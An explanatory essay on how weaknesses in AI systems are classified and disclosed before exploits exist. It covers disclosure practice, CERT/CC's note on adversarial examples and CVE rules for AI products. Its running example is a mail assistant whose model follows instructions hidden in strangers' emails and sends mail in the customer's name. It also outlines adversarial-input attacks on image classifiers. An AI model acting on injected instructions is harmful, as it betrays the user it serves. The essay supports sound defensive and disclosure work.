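# Classifying and Disclosing Weaknesses in AI Systems Before Any Exploit Exists

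## Weaknesses, hazards, vulnerabilities and exploits

A weakness in an AI system is any property of the system that could contribute to harm, whether or not anyone knows how to exploit it. Some weaknesses are mistakes. For example, a programmer might reserve too little memory for a file name, so that a long enough name crashes the program. Others follow from the way engineers build a whole class of systems, so every product in the class has them, even if its code contains no mistakes. Software companies and security researchers have had decades to agree on how to handle mistakes, but they have agreed on much less about design weaknesses, especially those that nobody has yet turned into an attack. Somebody still has to decide how to classify such a weakness, whom to tell first, and whether to tell the public at all.

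A company might sell a mail assistant built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply). The assistant reads a customer's incoming messages and can send mail in the customer's name. It cannot reliably tell the customer's instructions from text in a message, because the model receives both as one stream of words. The assistant might therefore follow instructions in a stranger's email. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text from an outside source that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions.

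Suppose nobody has ever tried this attack on the product, and nobody at the company made a mistake. Its engineers took a model that works as such models normally do and gave it access to a mailbox. Is there anything to report, and if so, to whom?

### The terms

Even *weakness*, the most basic term, has no agreed meaning. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists four definitions. The widest is a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior", which the mail assistant clearly has. Another is "poor coding practices", and by that definition the assistant may have no weakness. The widest definition is the useful one here because it doesn't require that anyone made an error or that anyone can attack the system.

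A vulnerability is something narrower. The standard definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The guide counts design decisions among the possible causes, along with software defects and bad configuration. The word "implicit" matters because, according to MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, a security policy usually exists only in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. The mail company never wrote down that strangers may not give the assistant orders, but its engineers surely assumed it, so by CERT/CC's definition the assistant is vulnerable from the day it ships.

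Other definitions count a weakness as a vulnerability only if an attacker could exploit it. The CVE Program, which issues public identifiers for vulnerabilities, applies a test of this kind. A weakness can pass this test before anyone has exploited it, but someone then has to judge whether an attack is possible, and people judge this differently.

An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines it as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, and adds that the effect may be only to prove that the vulnerability exists. A paragraph of ordinary prose can exploit a vulnerability in a language model, so "method" fits better than "software".

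An incident is an event, whereas the other terms describe conditions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026), a proposal for a common way to report problems in AI systems, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. CERT/CC also counts attempts. If the assistant receives a malicious message and ignores it, that is an incident under CERT/CC's definition but arguably not under *FLARE-AI*'s.

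"Hazard" comes from safety engineering, and the OECD uses it for events or conditions that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they record is that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability". They use "flaw" as the broadest term, which applies whether or not an attacker is involved.

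A design hazard is a weakness that results from how a system or class of systems is built, and that no attack or accident has yet tied to harm in a particular product. An exploitable flaw is a weakness in an identifiable product that an attacker can reach and use to break a security or safety policy. The mail assistant at first looks like a design hazard, but people would disagree about whether it is already an exploitable flaw before anyone has tried to exploit it.

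These distinctions are even harder to draw because models often make ordinary mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, since users and the vendor both expect some misses, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Similarly, a report of a reliable way for outsiders to command the mail assistant would tell the company far more than a report of one muddled summary.

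### Three meanings of "no exploit exists"

People use the phrase "before any exploit exists" for at least three situations: nobody has shown an attack; somebody has demonstrated one, in a laboratory or on their own account, but nobody has used it against a victim; or attackers have used one, but nobody has recorded any harm.

Strictly, "before any exploit exists" is true only of the first case, because a demonstration is already an exploit by CERT/CC's definition. People still use the phrase more loosely because managers care more about whether anyone has been harmed.

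None of this depends on where the weakness lies. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels: the configuration of one installed system, the implementation (the code that a vendor ships), the protocol that many implementations follow, and the algorithm. A memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, is at the implementation level. The weakness of MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, is at the algorithm level: attackers can produce two different files with the same fingerprint. Spring and colleagues date practical attacks of this kind to 2008, so a weakness purely in design can acquire an exploit. A coding error can also remain in a product for years without anyone finding a way to reach it.

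The table reduces the four levels to two, design and faulty component, and divides each by the state of the evidence. All six examples are invented and concern the mail assistant. The faulty component is the part of the program that opens attachments.

| State of the evidence | Weakness in the design | Weakness in one faulty component |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown an attack | A reviewer notes that the assistant reads strangers' mail, can send mail and cannot separate instructions from text | A reviewer finds a memory error in the attachment reader; no one knows whether an outsider can trigger it |
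| Someone has demonstrated an attack; nobody has used it | A researcher writes to a test account of their own, and the assistant sends a harmless reply that its user never requested | A researcher builds a file that crashes the attachment reader on a test machine |
| Attacks have occurred; no harm is on record | Logs show that strangers' messages made customers' assistants send mail; no customer has reported a loss | Logs show hostile files crashing customers' attachment readers, which restarted; no customer has reported a loss |

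The rows can be wrong for different reasons. "Nobody has shown an attack" depends on how hard people have looked, and a criminal who had a working method would keep quiet about it. "No harm is on record" depends on someone being able to notice harm. Harm from the mail assistant could easily go unnoticed, because a message it sent on a stranger's orders looks like any other message from the customer's account, whereas a crash leaves a trace.

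Weaknesses in different columns need different repairs. The company can correct its attachment reader and ship the new version, but nobody can quickly correct the way language models read everything as text. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the cause in place. The mail assistant is fairly easy to mitigate because it is what MITRE calls a "composite", a case in which several weaknesses must be present together for a vulnerability to arise, and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. If the company removes the assistant's ability to send mail, or requires the user to approve each outgoing message, a stranger's text can still confuse the model but can do far less harm.

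### Coordinated disclosure

When someone outside a company finds a vulnerability, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure: the finder tells the developer privately, and the public learns of it later, usually after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC boils it down to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking, "What actions should I take in response to this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The most recent official guidance comes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, together with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Between CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) and the CERT/CC guide, the steps for a faulty attachment reader would run like this:

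1. The finder sends the company a report with a summary of the problem and, ideally, a minimal demonstration. The company acknowledges it within a set time; CISA suggests two to three business days. If the company does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. Triage follows. Staff check that the report is accurate, judge how much danger it describes and rank it against everything else in the queue.
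3. Company and finder agree on an embargo, a period in which both keep the details private, and on a date when it ends.
4. The company develops a fix or a mitigation. The finder may test it before release, since the person who found the hole often knows best whether the patch covers it.
5. On the agreed date both publish. The company releases the fix and an advisory, and a CVE ID (the public identifier) lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. Customers then have to install the fix, and until they do they remain exposed.

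The embargo is the contested part of disclosure, and it exists because a public notice without a remedy can help attackers more than customers. But CISA warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same vulnerability on their own, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

If the mail assistant's design went through the same steps, the report would arrive without a demonstration, because none exists, and the people doing triage would have little basis for ranking it. The embargo would have no natural end, since no patch for the underlying confusion is coming, and every other company that sells a similar assistant should arguably be told in confidence too. The procedure can still help, because a few private weeks would let the company add an approval step before the assistant sends mail. But it assumes that the vendor can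 fix the problem, which is often false for design hazards.

### What hangs on the label

If the company's staff decide that the report describes a vulnerability, the security team handles it under a deadline, and customers eventually get an advisory. If they decide that it describes a known limitation of language models, it probably goes on a list of product improvements. No deadline applies, and nobody tells the customers, including those who would have switched off sending right away had they known.

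Outside the company the label matters even more. Spring and colleagues described in 2020 how widely CVE IDs are used. Every entry in the US National Vulnerability Database must have one. When a US federal rule requires agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, readers usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanning tools look up a product's version and return the matching CVE IDs. So a weakness without an identifier can be well known among researchers while no one is responsible for dealing with it.

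Applying the label "vulnerability" too broadly also causes problems. Every accepted report takes time that staff could spend fixing something else, and customers who receive advisories that give them nothing to do learn to ignore advisories. A company that calls every conceivable misuse a vulnerability will therefore probably handle the serious ones worse.

### Security and safety engineering

Part of the confusion over labels arises because security and safety engineering developed separately, and people in both professions now study the same systems. Security specialists ask what an attacker wants, what the attacker can reach and how to block access, and they tend to take a weakness seriously once someone shows that it can be exploited. Safety engineers look for the conditions that make an accident possible.

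Safety researchers have thought longer about weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. The psychologist James Reason called them latent failures. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) examined disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. He distinguished active failures, which are operators' errors at the time, from latent failures, which designers and managers had introduced long before. He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" that stay in a body until something triggers the disease. As evidence, he used 180 reports of significant events at nuclear power plants, which industry analysts had traced to 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of those causes, while design deficiencies made up 33%.

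Reason argued that nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but people with enough access to a system and knowledge of it can assess its pathogens beforehand. He also acknowledged that the metaphor would be worthless if investigators could recognise latent failures only after a particular accident. Ten years later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) stated without that reservation that organisations can identify and remedy "latent conditions" before an adverse event. The article offers no new data on the point, and the worry seems fair for complicated systems in general. The mail assistant is an easier case, because anyone can write down its three properties from the product description and see how they combine.

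The 2000 article also popularised the picture of defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. In an accident they line up by chance, but an attacker can search for an alignment and reuse it, so a combination too unlikely to worry a safety engineer may still be worth an attacker's time. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, the systems engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) covers both accidents and attacks by giving "hazard/vulnerability" a single meaning: a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when it meets the worst-case environment. That environment includes a hostile stranger with an email account. Under this definition, the mail assistant already has a hazard and a vulnerability, even though no exploit exists.

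The two professions would not necessarily tell the same people. Reason wanted near misses and "free lessons" to circulate, and he held that the absence of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to Chernobyl. Security has embargoes because attackers, unlike reactors, read warnings and adapt. How much a warning gives away depends on what it contains. Customers can act on "Do not let an assistant that reads strangers' mail send mail without approval", and attackers learn very little from it that the product's own advertising had not already revealed. They would learn much more from the text of a message that reliably takes control of the assistant.

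## A public warning about a whole class of algorithms

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published Vulnerability Note VU#425163, "Machine learning classifiers trained via gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification attack". Most CERT/CC notes concern one product, but this one covered, at least in principle, every neural-network classifier in use. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, for example by labelling a photograph with the name of the thing it shows. Gradient descent is the usual way to train the neural networks behind modern classifiers. It repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce that error.

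Researchers already knew about the weakness and had published attacks on learning algorithms since 2004. Security staff were less likely to know about it, and the note described it in a format familiar to them.

### What the note claims

Take a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs. In the note's notation, x is a photograph, written as a list of numbers for the colour of each pixel, and y is its label, say "stop". The network is a function f, and θ is the long list of adjustable numbers that determines how f behaves. The loss function L measures how far the network's answer f(θ, x) is from y. Ideal training would find

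θ* = the θ that minimises E[ L( f(θ, x), y ) ],

where E stands for the average over all the photographs and labels the network might meet. For a neural network, finding θ* is often computationally out of reach. Gradient descent therefore settles for θ̂, a "good enough" approximation, and f(θ̂, x) is the finished classifier's answer to the photograph x.

The vulnerability is that an attacker can find another photograph, x′, for which three things hold:

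- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than ε;
- f(θ̂, x) has the label y;
- f(θ̂, x′) has a different label y′, which the attacker can choose freely.

The attacker never touches θ̂. The program runs exactly as its makers built it, and only the input changes.

CERT/CC's note doesn't specify how large ε can be or how to measure the difference. Its phrase "some arbitrary" ε is best read as a change too small for a person to notice or care about. The claim would be false if ε could be any number, however tiny, because a network's output varies continuously with its input, so a small enough change to a clearly classified photograph doesn't change the label. Researchers usually specify both the size and the measure. A common test lets the attacker shift every colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

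Some of CERT/CC's own examples don't fit that test. One is a pair of glasses frames that makes face recognition name the wrong person. Another is a set of stickers on a closed road that made a Tesla change lanes in 2019. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the change is small only when measured by the number of pixels altered.

The note also attributes the vulnerabilities to gradient descent, which is doubtful. It offers no evidence that neural networks trained another way would be safe. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that the field has struggled even to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist. "Trained via gradient descent" is better read as a description of the affected systems.

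### How CERT/CC handled it

CERT/CC called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm". Because the information described no specific instance, CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none. There was therefore no embargo or patch date.

CERT/CC's note shows a base score of 0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, and all the component fields are blank. The 0 almost certainly means that nobody filled in the form, not that the weakness is harmless, because CERT/CC's public listing also shows 0 beside a memory flaw in Microsoft Excel.

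CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered inputs to the training examples, and ordinary defence in depth, which puts other safeguards around the classifier. It also warned that cleaning up the input beforehand and hiding the gradient both fail against an attacker who knows about them. Customers could use that warning to reject sales claims that rely on either method.

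Exploits already existed when the note appeared. CERT/CC estimated that an attack would take from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time, and its Tesla example was a working demonstration, but it reported no attacks on victims. The note therefore covered a few products with an exploitable flaw and a vast number where the flaw was still a design hazard, and readers could not tell from it which kind they owned.

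### Robustness since 2020

Adversarial training is still the main defence, and it has improved but has not solved the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled figures for 186 defended image classifiers from a public leaderboard. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the most robust model labels 78.8% of untouched photographs correctly. When an automated attacker can shift each colour value by up to 4 steps, accuracy falls to 62.12%, so the attack succeeds on about one in five of the photographs that the model would otherwise get right. Defended models are also less accurate on untouched ImageNet photographs, by an average of 8.5 percentage points compared with undefended models of the same architecture.

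The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, but more recent work gives no sign of a breakthrough. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers, the strongest of which scores 62.3% under the same kind of attack. To look beyond small changes, they used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time.

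That result is less bad than it sounds, because when a person must side with one of two models that disagree, the pair averages 50% by construction. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This shows that a model can resist changes smaller than ε and still have different category boundaries from people.

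Larger models are more robust to attack, but robustness improves slowly with size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that using ten times more training data cut the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and making models ten times larger cut it by 13.4%.

Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and argue that language models pose harder problems. The note's formula uses ε to limit how much the input can change, because replacing a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign is not an attack on the classifier. Jailbreaks, which some later CERT/CC notes cover, have no original input to stay close to, because the developer never wants the forbidden output, whatever the user typed. "Harmful" output also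 has no exact definition to replace y′ in the formula. For image classifiers, researchers can at least measure how far they are from a solution.

### What if the flaw had a CVE ID?

CERT/CC gave the note its own number but no CVE ID, so vulnerability scanners had nothing to match. Later in 2020, three of the four people who wrote the note joined the statistician April Galyardt in a thought experiment about what would have happened if it had received one. Spring and colleagues start from the four levels (configuration, implementation, protocol and algorithm) because a vulnerability's level largely determines who can repair it.

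An administrator can fix a bad configuration, such as a folder of system programs that any user can overwrite, and a vendor can fix its own code. A flaw in a protocol such as Bluetooth affects every product that follows it, and the standards body has to revise the protocol. A flaw in an algorithm can spread further, because network protocols use cryptographic algorithms as building blocks, and a broken one affects everything built on it. MD5, a broken hash function that received a CVE ID, has a published internet standard, but nobody maintains gradient descent, whose basic form for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s.

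Spring and colleagues then considered how the hypothetical ID would affect the six stages of vulnerability management. *Discovery* would hardly change, except that everyone who wrote one of the more than 1,900 papers published since 2014 would count as a vulnerability researcher.

*Report intake* would have trouble immediately, because staff there rank reports by severity. CVSS scores assume a reasonable worst case. Because the algorithm could be in anything, that might be an attacker crashing a car over a network, without a password or any action by the user. This scores 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidential data. The same weakness therefore scores 0 in the note and 10.0 in the paper, and neither number helps anyone set priorities. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was at fault.

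During *analysis*, a security team first checks whether it has the vulnerable component. Few organisations could tell whether their systems were trained with a particular algorithm, and vendors might refuse to say because they consider the choice of algorithm intellectual property. *Coordination* lacks the same information, since no list shows which products use which algorithms. The researchers who found the problem would also wonder why anyone was assigning an identifier to something they had published years earlier.

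At the *disclosure* stage, security researchers normally warn the vendor and wait, while machine-learning researchers tend to publish without warning anyone, a practice Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification" paradigm. Spring and colleagues thought the two customs would almost certainly conflict, but declined to predict which would prevail.

*Response* means finding the affected systems and protecting them. Scanners could not detect the algorithm, so the ID would have no effect unless staff annotated their inventories by hand. Even then, they might learn exactly which systems were vulnerable but have no fix to apply. The more hopeful outcome was that owners would discover they depended on more vulnerable systems than they had thought, and would reconsider whether they needed those systems or how well they had protected them.

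The paper makes no final recommendation. Spring and colleagues read the CVE Program's rules of the time as supporting a single CVE ID for the note. But several of them and their CERT/CC colleagues preferred to treat it as a type of weakness, suited to a CWE entry, because the algorithm had no owner and not every trained model receives input from attackers. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE ID, and no prompt fix was possible here.

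### An identifier for one trained model

Spring and colleagues also considered giving the ID to a trained model, the file that training produces. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from two widely used person detectors. They named the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

A trained model looks much more like a product than an algorithm does, because it has a version and people may download and use it for years. There may be a precedent in a 2019 CVE ID for a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models. Advice about a trained model can also be more specific than advice about gradient descent in general. For example, someone who runs a person detector at a gate can require uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt.

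One algorithm produces many models. Spring and colleagues believed that every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so if models were given CVE IDs, every release would carry an open one, probably with a "critical" score. They expected several hundred IDs a year at most, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. Assigning them would require someone to decide which near-copies of a popular model count as the same one. They also worried that researchers who saw an ID as a black mark would stop sharing their models.

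### Does a warning about everything help anyone?

A sceptic would say that a notice covering every neural-network classifier does not help anyone decide which system to examine first, and that without a fix it only adds to the backlog of unresolved warnings. British government practice lends this some support. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) reports that the government does not disclose vulnerabilities in software that is "vulnerable-by-design" because, in the government's view, fixing a single flaw in it brings no security benefit.

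That reasoning applies to single flaws, though. If repairing them one by one is pointless, it is more useful to warn people that the whole class is unsafe, as VU#425163 did. Lohn and Hoffman themselves conclude that disclosure should be aimed more at users and their security managers, because a vendor without a patch can do little. Users can still act, for example by turning off face unlock on their phones.

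Spring and colleagues expected a different benefit. Machine-learning researchers and the people who run systems lacked a common vocabulary, and a shared identifier would give them something to discuss. The gap was evident in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which reported that 25 of 28 businesses surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and that security analysts generally thought of the risk as futuristic. Microsoft cited the CERT/CC note as the first of its kind when it urged those analysts to act. The citation shows that the note reached readers outside CERT/CC, but these readers already had ties to it, since researchers at CERT/CC's parent institute had contributed to the project that Microsoft was announcing.

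The note could also be misread. Wendt's *Position Paper* (2022), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, cited it as evidence of "on-going" attacks, although the note describes only what attackers could do and what researchers had demonstrated.

The two professions were still not working closely together in July 2022, when Spring helped to organise a workshop on the subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's advice that they collaborate more closely. Participants also wanted to extend existing security processes to AI rather than build separate ones, but many opposed telling the public about every vulnerability.

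None of these sources shows that an operator changed a system because of VU#425163. The sceptic is probably right about security teams that work through a list of CVE IDs, because the note never appears on it. But someone deciding whether a face-recognition camera alone should unlock a laboratory door would learn from the note to add a second check, even if no one had yet attacked that particular camera.

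## What the CVE Program accepts as a vulnerability in an AI product

CERT/CC's warning about gradient descent never received a CVE ID. Organisations deciding today whether to assign an ID to a similar weakness follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and renumbered several rules that people still cite by their version 4.0 numbers.

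The program began in 1999, when security tool vendors had no common names for vulnerabilities. MITRE wrote all the records until 2016. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign IDs within an agreed scope, now do most of the work. There were 480 CNAs in October 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), and 46,959 records had been published in the previous year. Many CNAs are suppliers, so the company that sells a product often decides whether the product has a vulnerability. An organisation called a Root supervises each CNA, and "CNAs of last resort" take cases that no other CNA will handle. The same rules apply to AI companies that assign IDs for flaws in other people's software under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*.

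The rulebook separates what CNAs must do, should do and may do. Most of the tests for a vulnerability are only recommendations, so two CNAs can decide the same case differently without either breaking a rule.

### The tests for a vulnerability

In the first part of its definition, the program describes a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone could exploit in a product, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, whether data stays secret, unaltered and accessible). After a semicolon, it adds CERT/CC's definition, which is based on violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The rulebook does not specify whether a case must satisfy both parts or only one. This hardly matters for the mail assistant, because a stranger who sends mail in a customer's name both causes such harm and violates a policy. It matters more for a model that writes something its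 developer forbade, which may violate a policy without affecting anyone's data.

Neither part requires an attack to have happened, but under rule 4.2.2.1 the CNA needs "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists. The program lets each CNA judge what is reasonable.

Rule 4.1.2 requires a security impact, such as more access for an attacker or less availability for the owner. It therefore excludes a chatbot error such as getting a date wrong.

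Insecure default settings are harder to classify. Under rule 4.1.4 in version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), CNAs should treat them as vulnerabilities. The current rule, 4.1.3, keeps that advice and adds detail. CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if it surprises users or enables direct exploitation, but they may exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. A supplier could therefore keep a design hazard off the CVE list by describing it thoroughly in the manual. The exemption has some justification, since customers who read the warning can act on it, but few customers read manuals. A default can also be both widely known and directly exploitable, and the rules do not specify which consideration takes precedence.

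Under Rule 4.1.6, getting past a defence that nobody expects to be perfect, such as a spam filter, is normally not a vulnerability. The exceptions include a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific bug in the supplier's implementation. Version 4.0 had a different exception, for products that explicitly claim to detect a pattern and then miss it. The change probably helps AI companies that advertise filters against malicious prompts, because one missed prompt no longer qualifies as a vulnerability just because the company claimed to detect it. A method that defeats such a filter nearly every time might still show that the technique is fundamentally ineffective.

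### How many IDs, and on what conditions

CNAs count two flaws as separate vulnerabilities if someone could fix one without fixing the other (rule 4.1.9, formerly 4.1.10). If a memory overflow happens only when a number has already overflowed, the two count as one vulnerability. Products share a CVE ID if they share the same faulty code; otherwise, each should have its own.

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality or specification of another product. If there is a secure way to use it, each vulnerable implementation must have its own CVE ID. If there is no secure way, one ID must cover them all. This may be the most important CVE rule for design hazards in AI, because it links who is at fault to whether secure use is possible, which engineers can investigate.

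Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix is available, even for abandoned products. The lack of a fix for prompt injection is therefore not a reason to refuse an ID. However, some organisations require anything with a CVE ID to be fixed quickly, and the CVE Program cannot change those policies.

Rule 4.2.3 is stricter than most. CNAs must not use the type of technology, such as AI or machine learning, as the sole basis for a decision. At an October 2024 workshop for CNAs, the presenters summed this up as open season on cloud, AI and "anything", but added that CNAs keep their discretion (CVE Program, 2024). The rule forbids only one reason for refusing, so a CNA that doesn't want to assign a CVE ID to an AI problem can still find the evidence too thin or the default too well known.

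Finally, a CVE ID is for public use. A CNA can reserve one during an embargo, but must reject it if nobody will disclose the vulnerability. The published record must name at least one affected product. CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, which listed no vendors, would not have met that requirement as written.

### When the supplier refuses

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right of first refusal on assigning a CVE ID. If it declines, the next step depends on whether the vulnerability is already public.

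If a suspected vulnerability is public and the supplier declines to assign a CVE ID or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that it does, it must direct another CNA to assign the ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A supplier that has announced in advance that it will not assign IDs immediately loses its chance to assign the ID.

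If the vulnerability is still private and the supplier denies that it exists, the finder has to use the dispute process (rule 4.6). The two sides should first try to settle the matter themselves, and a formal procedure follows if they fail. Version 4.2.0 added a shortcut for when the supplier agrees that the vulnerability exists but doesn't want to assign it a CVE ID. The finder can then ask a CNA of last resort to assign one, or assign it directly if the finder is a CNA with the right scope.

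A finder therefore gets a decision on a timetable only after publishing, and has to negotiate until then. This gives people with a disputed report a reason to publish early, which conflicts with the coordinated disclosure that most of the program's members prefer.

According to one comment at the 2024 workshop, the program has no mechanism to block an assignment, so a supplier that declines to write a record can only dispute it after someone else writes it. A disputed record stays on the list with a tag and an explanation. Since August 2026, a CNA must offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict disclosure, or it effectively gives up its right of first refusal. That could matter to AI companies that take reports mainly through bug bounties with confidentiality terms.

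A CNA that still cannot decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort should assign a CVE ID, so that people at least have a name for the "Vulnerability-like" issue (rule 4.4.3).

### MD5 and the passage of time

A product can become vulnerable without changing. Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may recognise new vulnerabilities, or new types of vulnerability, because of "sociotechnical and other changes". The program mentions growth in computing power, which made old cryptographic algorithms insecure, and a change in attitudes towards protocols that send data unencrypted.

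One of its examples is the broken hash function MD5 (CVE-2004-2761). CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, republishes the record as *CVE-2004-2761 (GCVE-0-2004-2761)* (2009). The record describes a fault in the algorithm itself and doesn't single out any company's use of it. It dates from January 2009 and cites attacks on MD5 signatures in X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. By then attackers had become better able to break MD5, though the algorithm hadn't changed since the early 1990s.

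MD5 is a precedent for giving one CVE ID to an algorithm used in many products. It is a weaker precedent for acting before an exploit exists, because its record appeared only after researchers had demonstrated an attack. People who relied on MD5 could also switch to a stronger hash function, whereas no language model yet reliably ignores instructions from untrusted sources.

The example of unencrypted protocols may fit AI products better. These protocols became unacceptable because users and engineers came to expect encryption, not because of a mathematical breakthrough. If buyers come to expect an assistant to ask before it sends mail, rule 4.1.13 would allow, but not require, a CNA to call an assistant that doesn't ask vulnerable, even if the product hasn't changed. But if a consensus forms around such an issue, rule 4.4.4 requires the program to consider changing its guidance.

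### Types in CWE, instances in CVE

The CVE list records particular vulnerabilities in particular products, while MITRE's companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), records types of weakness. Each CVE record must state the type or cause of its vulnerability, preferably with a CWE number, although the rules now allow a CNA that cannot yet determine the cause to add it later.

CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, describes products that build a language model's prompt from outside data so that the model cannot distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages list it alongside matching CVE records, including CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025. In several version ranges of GitLab's commercial software development platform, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a ticket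 that only certain people should see. An administrator can use that record to find out which release to install, but CWE-1427 is more useful to someone designing a product that doesn't exist yet.

According to the change history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), contributors proposed text on prompt injection in March and August 2023, but Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian did not submit the entry that became CWE-1427 until June 2024.

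CWE-1039 likewise covers adversarial inputs, such as the altered photographs in VU#425163. A design hazard can thus have a CWE entry without a CVE record. However, no one in particular has to respond to a CWE entry, because it does not list a supplier or affected versions.

Choosing the type also takes judgement. At the 2025 workshop, MITRE staff urged CNAs to record a vulnerability's root cause, not just its impact, and complained that many choose labels too general to be useful. The mail assistant has at least two plausible root causes, and a CNA may list both: the way it builds prompts (CWE-1427) and the decision to let it send mail unsupervised.

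### The mail assistant under the rules

Suppose the company sells its assistant to the public with unsupervised sending switched on, and a reviewer reports the design without demonstrating an attack. A CNA would work through roughly these steps.

1. *Product.* The assistant is on sale and has a name and a version, so a record could identify it.
2. *Impact.* A stranger who can send mail as the customer has gained access. The report passes rule 4.1.2.
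3. *Default settings.* Unsupervised sending is how the product arrives, and it could allow direct exploitation. The CNA should count that as a vulnerability unless the company has documented the danger well enough for the exemption.
4. *Evidence.* The reviewer has a product description and a list of attacks on similar products. Whether this is "reasonable evidence" that a stranger can exploit this assistant is debatable, and the report is most likely to fail here.
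5. *Counting.* The assistant's three properties are dangerous only in combination, so they make one vulnerability. A rival's assistant would get its own ID under rule 4.2.14, because a secure way of using a language model for mail exists: ask the user before sending.
6. *Publication.* Somebody has to intend to make the vulnerability public.

One harmless test on the researcher's own account would supply what is missing at step 4 and leave the company little ground for refusing an ID. Without the test, a sympathetic CNA could still cite the GitLab record as proof that such attacks work and apply the rule that doubtful cases should get an ID, but a supplier judging its own product has less reason to be sympathetic.

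Small changes in the facts alter the outcome:

| Change in the facts | Likely result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message can only garble a summary | No ID, because there is no security impact | 4.1.2 |
| The assistant asks before sending by default, and the customer turned this off despite a clear warning | No ID, because an authorised user chose the setting | 4.1.3.5 |
| A researcher gets one message past the company's filter for malicious instructions, and the assistant does nothing with it | No ID, because nobody expects the filter to be perfect | 4.1.6 |
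| Only the company's own staff have ever used the assistant | No ID, because the product was never publicly available | 4.2.10 |
| The company refuses because "this is AI" | The reason is invalid; a Root reviews the refusal if the vulnerability is public | 4.2.3, 4.2.1 |
| No one can cure the model's underlying confusion | An ID is still possible | 4.2.7 |

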